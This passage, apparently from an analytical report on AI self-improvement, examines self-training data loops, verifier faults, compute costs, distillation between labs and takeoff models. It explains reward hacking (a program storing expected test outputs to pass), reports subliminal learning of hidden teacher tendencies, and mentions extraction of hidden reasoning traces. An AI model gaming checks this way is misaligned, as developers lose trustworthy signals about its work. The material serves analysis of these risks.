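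The argument leaves a lot of room for the data loop. It allows for a Go program to improve by training on games it generated itself, because the rules decide who won. It allows the same for theorem-proving with a sound proof checker, and for programs whose speed is measured on a trusted benchmark. In all these cases the share of human-written data can fall to zero. Its term "symbolic model synthesis" covers any system that builds explicit programs, equations or causal models and tests them, including a neural network that does so. RLVR in mathematics and code already has the outside test that the argument requires.

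They also show that a loop may need less and less outside data, as long as the total correction over all the rounds is large enough. Suppose that each new model is a mixture of the old model and the true distribution. If the share of the true distribution is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the original error eventually disappears. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever.

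Zenil and colleagues' objection is stronger for a general intelligence explosion. A Go program can use the same rules forever, but a system that keeps moving into new fields would need new tests and might have to write them itself. In open-ended science, researchers often have to decide what to measure before they can check anything. Zenil and colleagues identify a problem that a loop with a fixed verifier doesn't solve, though they don't prove that AI can't choose its own measurements and tests. They suggest experiments and measurements as sources of correction that don't require a human.

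### Faults that get past the check

Even a trusted test can measure the wrong thing. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. For example, if a programming task has three test cases, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass. If 4 in 100 attempts solve the task properly and 1 in 100 cheats this way, a fifth of the accepted attempts are cheats. A student model that imitates the accepted attempts will cheat 20% of the time, up from 1%, while the pass rate rises from 5% to 100%.

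Stronger selection can make the problem worse. Song and colleagues ran knock-out tournaments in which a model compared answers in pairs. Later rounds generally improved accuracy by less than earlier ones, since the wrong answers that remained were those the model was worst at detecting. Combining different checks helps somewhat. For the largest Qwen 2 model, no single grading method had a gap above 2.5 points, but keeping only the answers that passed all three methods gave a gap of 3.7. All three checks used the same model, however, so none could correct for knowledge the model lacked.

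Correct answers can also come from unsound reasoning, as in the counting problem from the first section. How often this happens depends partly on the type of question. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 10% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. On questions with four options, it guesses right in another 22.5% of attempts, so about 31% of the accepted traces contain sound reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, about 99% do. Real mistakes aren't random guesses, but developers who want good traces should still avoid multiple-choice questions, or check the steps as well as the answer.

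Other faults can pass from teacher to student without showing in the data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Truthful AI and elsewhere reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They set up a teacher model to favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any that broke the required format. A student trained on the remaining sequences became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies could pass on in a similar way, even through mathematical reasoning traces with correct answers.

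The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, but the data loop often uses the same base model for both, as DeepSeek's did. A verifier that examines traces one by one may miss such a fault, because each trace may contain nothing wrong. To find it, the developer has to test the student's behaviour, including on tasks unrelated to the training data.

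## How much computing does one round cost, and what does it buy?

A round of self-training uses computing twice, first when the teacher writes its attempts and again when the student trains on the accepted ones. If the teacher succeeds fairly often, the two steps together use a tiny fraction of the computing that went into pre-training. But generating the data takes much more computing as successes become rarer. Reinforcement learning, which usually produces the teacher, takes even more and gives diminishing returns.

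### Counting operations

Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Writing a token takes about two operations for each active weight. Training on a token takes about six, because the algorithm also has to work out how to adjust each weight. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, use these two rules, which give:

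generation = 2 × teacher's active weights × tokens generated

training = 6 × student's active weights × tokens kept × passes over the data

tokens kept = tokens generated × acceptance rate

Suppose a teacher has 37 billion active weights, as many as DeepSeek-V3. It writes solutions that average 8,000 tokens, and the verifier accepts one in four. The developer keeps 800,000 solutions and trains a student with 32 billion weights on them for two passes. Those solutions total 6.4 billion tokens, so the teacher has to generate 25.6 billion.

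| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the traces | 2 × 37 billion × 25.6 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Training the student | 6 × 32 billion × 6.4 billion × 2 | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Pre-training V3-Base, for comparison | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The round uses about 0.13% as much computing as pre-training V3-Base, so the developer could run roughly 750 such rounds with the computing that pre-training took.

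Now suppose that the problems are so hard that the verifier accepts only one solution in a thousand. Training costs the same as before, but generation costs 250 times as much, or 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 14% of the pre-training run. In general, generation becomes the larger of the two costs once the acceptance rate falls below

teacher's active weights / (3 × student's active weights × passes)

which is 19% in this example, and one in six when teacher and student are the same size.

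On a fixed set of problems, each successful round reduces the computing needed for the next, because fewer of a better teacher's attempts are rejected. But the acceptance rate drops again when the developer switches to harder problems to keep the model improving.

The assumed trace length matters less. DeepSeek's final dataset for R1 averaged 5,355 tokens per sample, and using that length would cut both computing figures by a third. Contest problems need longer traces. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord gives about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem for the first R1 and 23,000 for the version released in May 2025. At 23,000 tokens, the round would take almost three times as much computing as at the assumed length, still under half a per cent of the computing used for pre-training.

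The formulas leave out the verifier's compute. Running a test suite takes little, but having a judge model as large as the teacher read every attempt roughly doubles the compute needed for generation.

### Operations and chip time

Counting operations can understate the chip time that generation takes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them and training on each one once would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, only 0.4% of the pre-training total.

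The chips therefore performed operations at perhaps a tenth of their pre-training speed. One likely reason is that a model generates tokens one at a time, whereas in training it can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Chips may also sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of organising the work and found that the one with less idle time reached about the same final performance sooner.

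If the same tenfold penalty applied to the example, the round would take a little over 1% as much compute as pre-training. If only one solution in a thousand were accepted, it would take more compute than pre-training. The real penalty is probably smaller when a developer generates traces in bulk, since no training process has to wait for them. Still, generation takes too much compute to ignore when a company trains on problems its model almost never solves.

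### What amplification is worth

A developer can also get better solutions by using more computing on each problem. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much extra training would bring the same improvement. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this for Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues used. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, a successor to AlphaGo Zero's, and varied how much they searched when playing. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

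Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He suggests that the two trade off so evenly because search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques, including search, longer reasoning and repeated sampling, and estimated how much inference compute can substitute for training compute in language models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a newer comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. One model needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that a model with ten times its training compute reached with 111,300.

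| Evidence | Extra computing per answer | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | 10 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tasks with sequential steps | 100 to 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, code and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| MIRI, GPQA Diamond | 14 times the tokens | 10 times |

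Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that depend on specific facts, because more reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The row for code and proofs covers tasks where a verifier can check a huge number of attempts using little compute. On these tasks, a given increase in inference compute replaces no more training compute than it does elsewhere, but the developer can keep increasing inference compute much further before the gains run out.

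Forethought condenses such results into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Inference here means the computing a finished model uses to answer. Increasing it a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude, counts as increasing pre-training computing by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25.

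We can also use the rule to quantify Branwen's argument for training on amplified traces. The teacher in the example would use about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to attempt each of 800,000 problems once. A hundred times as much compute per problem would total 1.4% of V3-Base's pre-training compute. If the rule holds, the solutions would be about as good as those of a model with 25 times the pre-training compute.

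The developer gets better answers only to those 800,000 problems, whereas a model with 25 times the pre-training would be better at everything else as well. The student has to apply the improvement to new problems, and experiments with repeated self-training suggest that much of it gets lost. Even so, the potential saving is large enough to remain worthwhile after a substantial loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some improvements made after training helped as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20, and cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

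### Why the gains flatten, and how training can restart them

Jones found that a trained network's playing strength follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the computing used for search. It rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

An example shows why a fixed model eventually stops gaining from more samples. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of solving a problem in the easiest 40% of a test, a 5% chance in the next 30%, and no chance in the hardest 30%. The developer then trains the model on its accepted solutions, which raises its success rate on the middle group to 50%. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The last column assumes that training also raises the success rate on the hardest group from zero to 1%.

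| Attempts per problem | Before training | After, hardest group still at zero | After, hardest group at one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 52% | 70% | 73% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Before training, going from one attempt to ten adds 30 percentage points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. After training, a single attempt does better in both cases. But if the model still solves none of the hardest problems, the developer only reaches the old limit with fewer attempts, and another round has almost no new solutions to train on. Amplification can restart the loop only if training lets the model solve some of those problems, even occasionally, because more sampling can then find new solutions for the next round.

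According to Forethought, many amplification techniques plateau no matter how much computing is added, and researchers need considerable time to find better ones. So the data loop may depend on the research loop for new ways to amplify a model.

### How well reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Ord argues that it gives the model very little information for the computing it uses. He estimates that each token of text still provides about three bits of information late in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, which provides at most one bit. That is about 30,000 times less information per token. On long software tasks, where an attempt can run to a million tokens, the ratio is about three million.

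A pass/fail verdict provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a verdict provides 0.011 bits on average, because the developer could have predicted failure every time and nearly always been right.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that learning whether a method works may be more useful than learning how somebody phrased a comment on the web. He suspects that the shortage of information makes the gains narrow, so that models improve greatly at the tasks developers train them on and little elsewhere.

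Training on finished traces avoids part of this compute, because an accepted trace gives the student a target at every token. A round of distillation uses little compute, but only if we don't count the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compares the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute per question raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the compute per question takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord combines this with the exchange rates above and estimates that it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from one GPT generation, or about 100 times the pre-training compute.

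The low information content can't explain this slow climb by itself. If it multiplied the computing needed for every gain by the same factor, the curve would shift along the logarithmic axis without getting flatter. The curve would flatten if information became scarcer as training went on, which might happen because models write longer traces as they learn.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the evidence as thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axes and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope, and OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. A developer who waited a year could then generate the same traces for much less,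 which might offset a large drop in the acceptance rate.

Khatri and colleagues ran the most extensive public study of the slope, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They describe a training run with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the share of unseen problems the model solves after an amount of computing C. It starts at R₀ and rises toward a ceiling, A. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, doubling the computing from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of the possible gain. A second doubling takes it to 94%, and a third to 98%.

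When the researchers fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, it closely predicted the next 50,000. Many popular refinements mainly helped the model reach its ceiling sooner, but others, including longer reasoning and larger batches of problems, raised the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

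Such a ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on about 53,000 mathematics problems, whereas a data loop can use a new base model and new problems in each round. Their result suggests that a developer who keeps the same model and problems will soon see little return, but it doesn't show how far the ceiling would rise from one round to the next. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) separates improvements that raise the ceiling from those that only speed up the approach to it. A higher test score alone doesn't show which kind of improvement a developer has made.

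Newer results leave open whether scores reach a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps of 8,192 attempts each. They fitted the scores with both the levelling curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. They also cite a report from Meta that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose along this kind of straight line.

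Even the straight line means diminishing returns, since each equal gain requires multiplying the total computing by the same factor. If ten times the computing adds ten points, the next ten take a hundred times the original amount. Something else has to make the line steeper for progress to speed up at a constant budget.

A successor model with more pre-training can gain more from its round of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training started higher and improved faster, and a mathematics model with a billion weights showed the same pattern. But each tenfold increase in pre-training text added only the same fixed amount to the rate of improvement, which is a weak basis for an accelerating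 loop.

Developers can also waste computing by dividing it badly. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) breaks the number of attempts into three factors:

attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

More attempts per problem make a rare success more likely, but leave less computing for other problems. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), early in training, a model learned more from the same amount of computing with five attempts per school word problem than with 64, although the gap later narrowed. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when they kept the total number of attempts per step constant. For problems that a model very rarely solves, finding easier problems that lead up to them may therefore be a better use of computing than brute-force sampling.

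### How laboratories divide their computing

No leading laboratory publishes what share of its computing goes into generating training data. The closest public figures are for reinforcement learning, and they suggest a steep rise. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models used around 1% as much computing as pre-training. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pre-training. In October 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

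Such a rise makes sense if companies want the best model for their money. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. But expanding reinforcement learning adds little to total compute only while its share is small. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, a further tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

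We can't tell from these shares how much computing goes into generating data. Reinforcement learning includes both writing attempts and updating the weights, and a company may count traces meant for a successor as research or as ordinary use of a finished model. The amount could be large. If V3-Base had written a tenth of the training text for a successor of its own size, and one in four of the tokens it generated had been accepted, generating that text would have added 13% to the computing used for pre-training.

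Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in late 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Companies could use that inference capacity to generate training data or to serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues list how laboratories divide their research spending between people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI progress could accelerate by itself.

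## Does distillation advance the strongest models or help others catch up?

Distilling a strong model into a weaker one gives the strong model's owner a cheaper product or helps a rival catch up, but it does not make the best available model stronger.

OpenAI's "mini" models are a current example. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with less computing can compete, treats them as distilled from the full-size models and infers from their speed that they plausibly have several times fewer weights. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score, GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scores 156.1, and GPT-5.4 mini, released twelve days later, scores 148.7. The mini model's score is close to the 150.0 of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August 2025, although the uncertainty range on each score is about ten points wide. The mini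 model did not raise OpenAI's best score, but if the essay is right about its size, OpenAI took about seven months to offer roughly its old flagship's performance in a much smaller model.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Students look remarkably efficient if one counts only their own training. In 2019 the AI company Hugging Face released DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept about 97% of BERT's performance on a standard set of language tests, and training it took about 3% as much compute. But Hugging Face couldn't have trained it without BERT. The full cost is

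teacher's training + running the teacher on the examples + student's training

This comes to at least 103% of BERT's training compute, for a slightly worse model. If ten such students share one teacher, each accounts for 10% of the teacher's training compute, so the total per student falls to about 13%, plus the compute used to run the teacher.

The 3% figure was the relevant one for Hugging Face because it could download BERT for free. A forecaster estimating what it takes to reach a capability for the first time also has to count the teacher's training.

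The difference matters because a real improvement in training methods can be used to train a stronger model. If researchers had found a way to train BERT from scratch with 3% of the compute, they could have used BERT's full compute budget to train a model as good as one trained the old way with 33 times that budget. Distillation didn't allow this because no model that strong existed to serve as the teacher. An estimate of software progress based only on each model's own training compute can fail to distinguish these two kinds of saving.

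The apparent saving also depends heavily on the test. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1's distilled students matched ordinary models' GPQA Diamond scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI is suspicious of so large a difference, so it also looks at broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills.

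### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a useful test of catching up because many come from companies with far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

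Converting points into months isn't straightforward. Eight points is also roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag varies by skill too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, adds that such comparisons are incomplete because they run every model in a simple standard setup rather than in the coding tools it was built to work with.

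A steady lag means that the followers are improving at the same rate as the leaders. If distillation cut the lag from seven months to four, the followers would make a one-time gain of three months' progress. After that, a follower that relied on distillation would again have to wait for its teacher to improve.

The lag doesn't show how much of the catching up is due to distillation, because companies can also copy each other's methods. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published few details. Epoch AI thinks that copying methods and training on a leader's outputs mainly help a company catch up, and that only its own innovations can take it past the leader. But catching up makes it easier to overtake later, since the company then has less distance to cover with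 its own ideas.

Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. Very small student models lose too much of the teacher's ability, and a follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation hasn't replaced research at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), which still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

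Distillation by rivals could slow progress at the frontier if it took away revenue that the leading companies would have spent on research. Epoch AI notes that if copying ever let followers skip the cost of research, the leaders would also have less incentive to pay for it. Price competition is already strong. Fortune (2026) cites Bank of America analysts who found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

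### Accusations of unauthorised distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about training on a rival's outputs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic also claimed that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, MiniMax acted as one would expect of a developer whose progress depends on Anthropic's.

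Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, extends the accusation to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
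| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that MiniMax's exchanges were 10,000 tokens each. At that length, Alibaba's alleged exchanges would total 1.5 trillion tokens, about 350 times as much text as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But much of that text might be useless for training, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much any student model improved. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its figures are hard for outsiders to check because it holds the logs.

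The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to infer a model's training from its performance. *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September figures for Moonshot cover the weeks before K3's release, but Anthropic says which models received the requests for only one ten-day period, when the vast majority went to its Opus models, not to Fable.

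On 30 September OpenAI also accused people associated with Moonshot of being at the core of a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and that OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, so requests made at the peak could not have contributed to that model.

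In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's commerce ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. The Straits Times reports in *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* that, after an American government advisory named six Chinese companies in September, the ministry called the claims "groundless" and a pretext for "industrial monopoly". Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory.

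Some of the alleged uses go beyond imitation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data. A model that only imitates a stronger model's text will struggle to surpass it. But if the stronger model grades its answers, the weaker one can search for its own solutions, including some that the stronger model would not have written. Access to a leader's model could therefore help a follower run its own data loop, though grading errors would limit the gains.

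### What hiding the traces changes

The leading closed developers no longer show customers the full reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the hidden text can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. Anthropic has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers got past such protections in July 2026 and recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report.

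A rival can still learn from a model's answers when its reasoning traces are completely hidden. In the counting problem from the first section, a rival that sees only "47" can use that answer to run RLVR, letting its own model search for working that leads to 47. This takes much more computing than imitating a trace, and it fails if the rival's model never finds the answer. Hiding traces therefore makes catching up harder, especially on the most difficult problems.

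Withholding the full traces doesn't affect the company's own data loop, since the company keeps them and can train on them. A developer can go further and withhold the whole model, as Branwen suggested. Published comparisons would then leave out the strongest model and understate the gap between open and closed models.

### More copies of an AI researcher

Students that take less compute to run could still speed up progress on the strongest models if the company that owns the teacher uses them for research. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips for research and uses 2,000 to run 1,000 copies of an AI researcher and 8,000 for experiments. It then distils the researcher into a student that needs a tenth as many chips per copy and, we assume for now, is just as good. The same 2,000 chips can now run 10,000 copies.

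How much faster research goes depends on how well extra researchers can manage without extra experiments. The table gives three illustrative cases.

| Assumption | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| Output depends only on the number of copies | 10 times |
| The elasticity of output to copies is 0.4 | 10^0.4, or 2.5 times |
| Each copy needs eight chips' worth of experiments to be useful | 1.2 times |

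In the last case, a copy and its experiments used to take ten chips and now take 8.2. The company does best to run about 1,220 copies and move most of the freed chips to experiments. The gain could not exceed 25%, however little computing the student needed, because experiments already used 80% of the chips. Epoch AI reports that most computing at AI companies does go to experiments, which makes the tenfold case look unrealistic. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas and have the same blind spots, so much of their work may be duplicated. Nor does adding copies shorten a training run that takes three months.

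The student is unlikely to be just as good, either, and small differences add up over a long task. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 98% of the time and the student 95%, and any mistake ruins the task. On ten-step tasks, the teacher succeeds 82% of the time and the student 60%, so ten times as many students finish about seven times as many tasks. They finish only about twice as many at 50 steps, and fewer than half as many at 100. A company would probably give its cheap copies short jobs with checkable results and keep the expensive model for long projects.

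### Cheaper traces for the next round

The student can also write training data. If running it takes a tenth as much computing as running the teacher, it needs less computing per accepted trace as long as its success rate is more than a tenth of the teacher's. R1's smallest student has about a twenty-fifth of R1's active weights and more than a third of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest. If its traces were as long as R1's, it would write about nine correct solutions with the computing R1 needs for one.

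This could matter most when successes are rare. In the earlier example where the verifier accepted one solution in a thousand, generating the data took 14% as much computing as pre-training V3-Base. An equally accurate student that used a tenth of the computing per attempt would bring that down to 1.4%. But a student is also likely to fall furthest behind its teacher on such problems. If only one in 20,000 of its attempts succeeded, each accepted trace would take twice as much computing as the teacher's.

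In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that companies were getting perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing" help from using AI in their own research, and it expected that to change within a few years. Companies with the most chips can run the most copies of an AI, so distillation inside a leading company might widen its lead, even as rivals use distillation to narrow it.

On their own, though, lower running costs speed up research by a constant factor. If a company distills every new flagship model into a student that costs a tenth as much to run, its research gets the same multiplier in each generation. Progress is faster than it would be without the students, but it accelerates only if the multiplier grows or something else in the loop strengthens from one generation to the next.

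## How do existing takeoff models treat self-generated data?

Researchers use takeoff models to estimate whether gains like these add up to an acceleration. Most of the models below count AI-written data as part of software progress, which they explain by research effort. Epoch AI leaves data out of its model, and Cunningham and colleagues let it grow with the economy. None of these models has a separate equation for AI-written traces, so none can show the data loop running while research stands still.

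### Synthetic data as software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI researchers while the stock of chips stayed constant. They attribute AI progress either to more computing power, used with more data of similar kinds, or to better software. They define software as basically everything except hardware, including techniques for obtaining good data. Their list of ways AI already helps with software research includes models that write their own training data, along with tools that complete code and summarise papers.

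One toy model measures progress in research papers. It starts with a single AI, and each AI writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop it before then.

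Existing takeoff models use a single number, r, to express the toy model's balance between more researchers and harder problems. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below. In the example, r is about 0.63 when each software doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it needs one and a half times as many.

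If a company reran last year's training script with this year's model and got better traces, the gain would have required no new research. It counts as software because it isn't hardware, but the toy model can only represent it as the result of research.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explicitly include synthetic data in their definition of software. They distinguish a software loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chips. They think there is about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress, and about a 90% chance if all three loops operate.

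The software loop is also the quickest. Davidson and colleagues estimate its main delay at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, but note that fine-tuning and other post-training takes much less. A round of training on traces could therefore finish well before the next big pre-training run, so their software loop already includes processes that run at quite different speeds. They call the choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary, and their argument doesn't rule out a separate loop for data.

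### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this reasoning into a simulation that starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. It uses three equations:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1 − β)

R = (b · L)^α · (c · E)^(1 − α)

L = d · S

S is the level of software, and Ṡ is how fast it rises. R is the research input, which combines AI labour (L) with computing for experiments (E). Labour grows in proportion to software because better software gets more research out of the same chips. λ is below one because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β is above zero because improvements get harder to find. α sets how much labour matters compared with experiments. The letters a to d are constants.

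If E is fixed, each doubling of software takes 2^(β − αλ) times as long as the one before. The paper's median estimates correspond to α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so at first each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last. Progress would slow down instead if ideas ran out slightly faster. With β at 0.35, each doubling would take about 3.5% more time than the last.

As with the distilled researchers in the previous section, progress speeds up by much less than the workforce grows. Forethought assumes that 30 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, giving 900 times as much labour. With the same values of α and λ, progress becomes about 15 times as fast. After considering surveys and other evidence, Forethought uses a median speed-up of eight times.

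A better set of reasoning traces would raise S, since this paper counts data as software. But in the equations, S can rise only if R is above zero. The simulation would therefore show no progress during the year when the first section's developer bans changes to its training code.

L could be extended to include the work of writing traces, but the estimates of λ and β reflect how researchers duplicate each other's work and run short of ideas. They don't measure what happens when a model runs short of problems with reliable verifiers.

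### Where data affects the simulation's results

The model has no equation for data, but data affects two of the numbers the user has to supply. One is r, which here equals αλ/β. Forethought starts from an estimate of r for computer vision and adjusts it step by step.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
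| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Gains from training on reasoning traces fall mainly under the post-training step, which also covers prompting and the software built around a model. The paper cites o1 as an example of what such techniques achieved. This step multiplies r by about 1.45. Without it, and with the other adjustments kept in proportion, the final r would be about 0.83 instead of 1.2, and progress in the median case would slow down from the start.

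That step is a judgement, and Forethought warns that returns to post-training might diminish strongly if the base model stays the same. Most of the repeated self-training experiments showed such diminishing returns. The adjustment is also much smaller than the paper's uncertainty about r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6.

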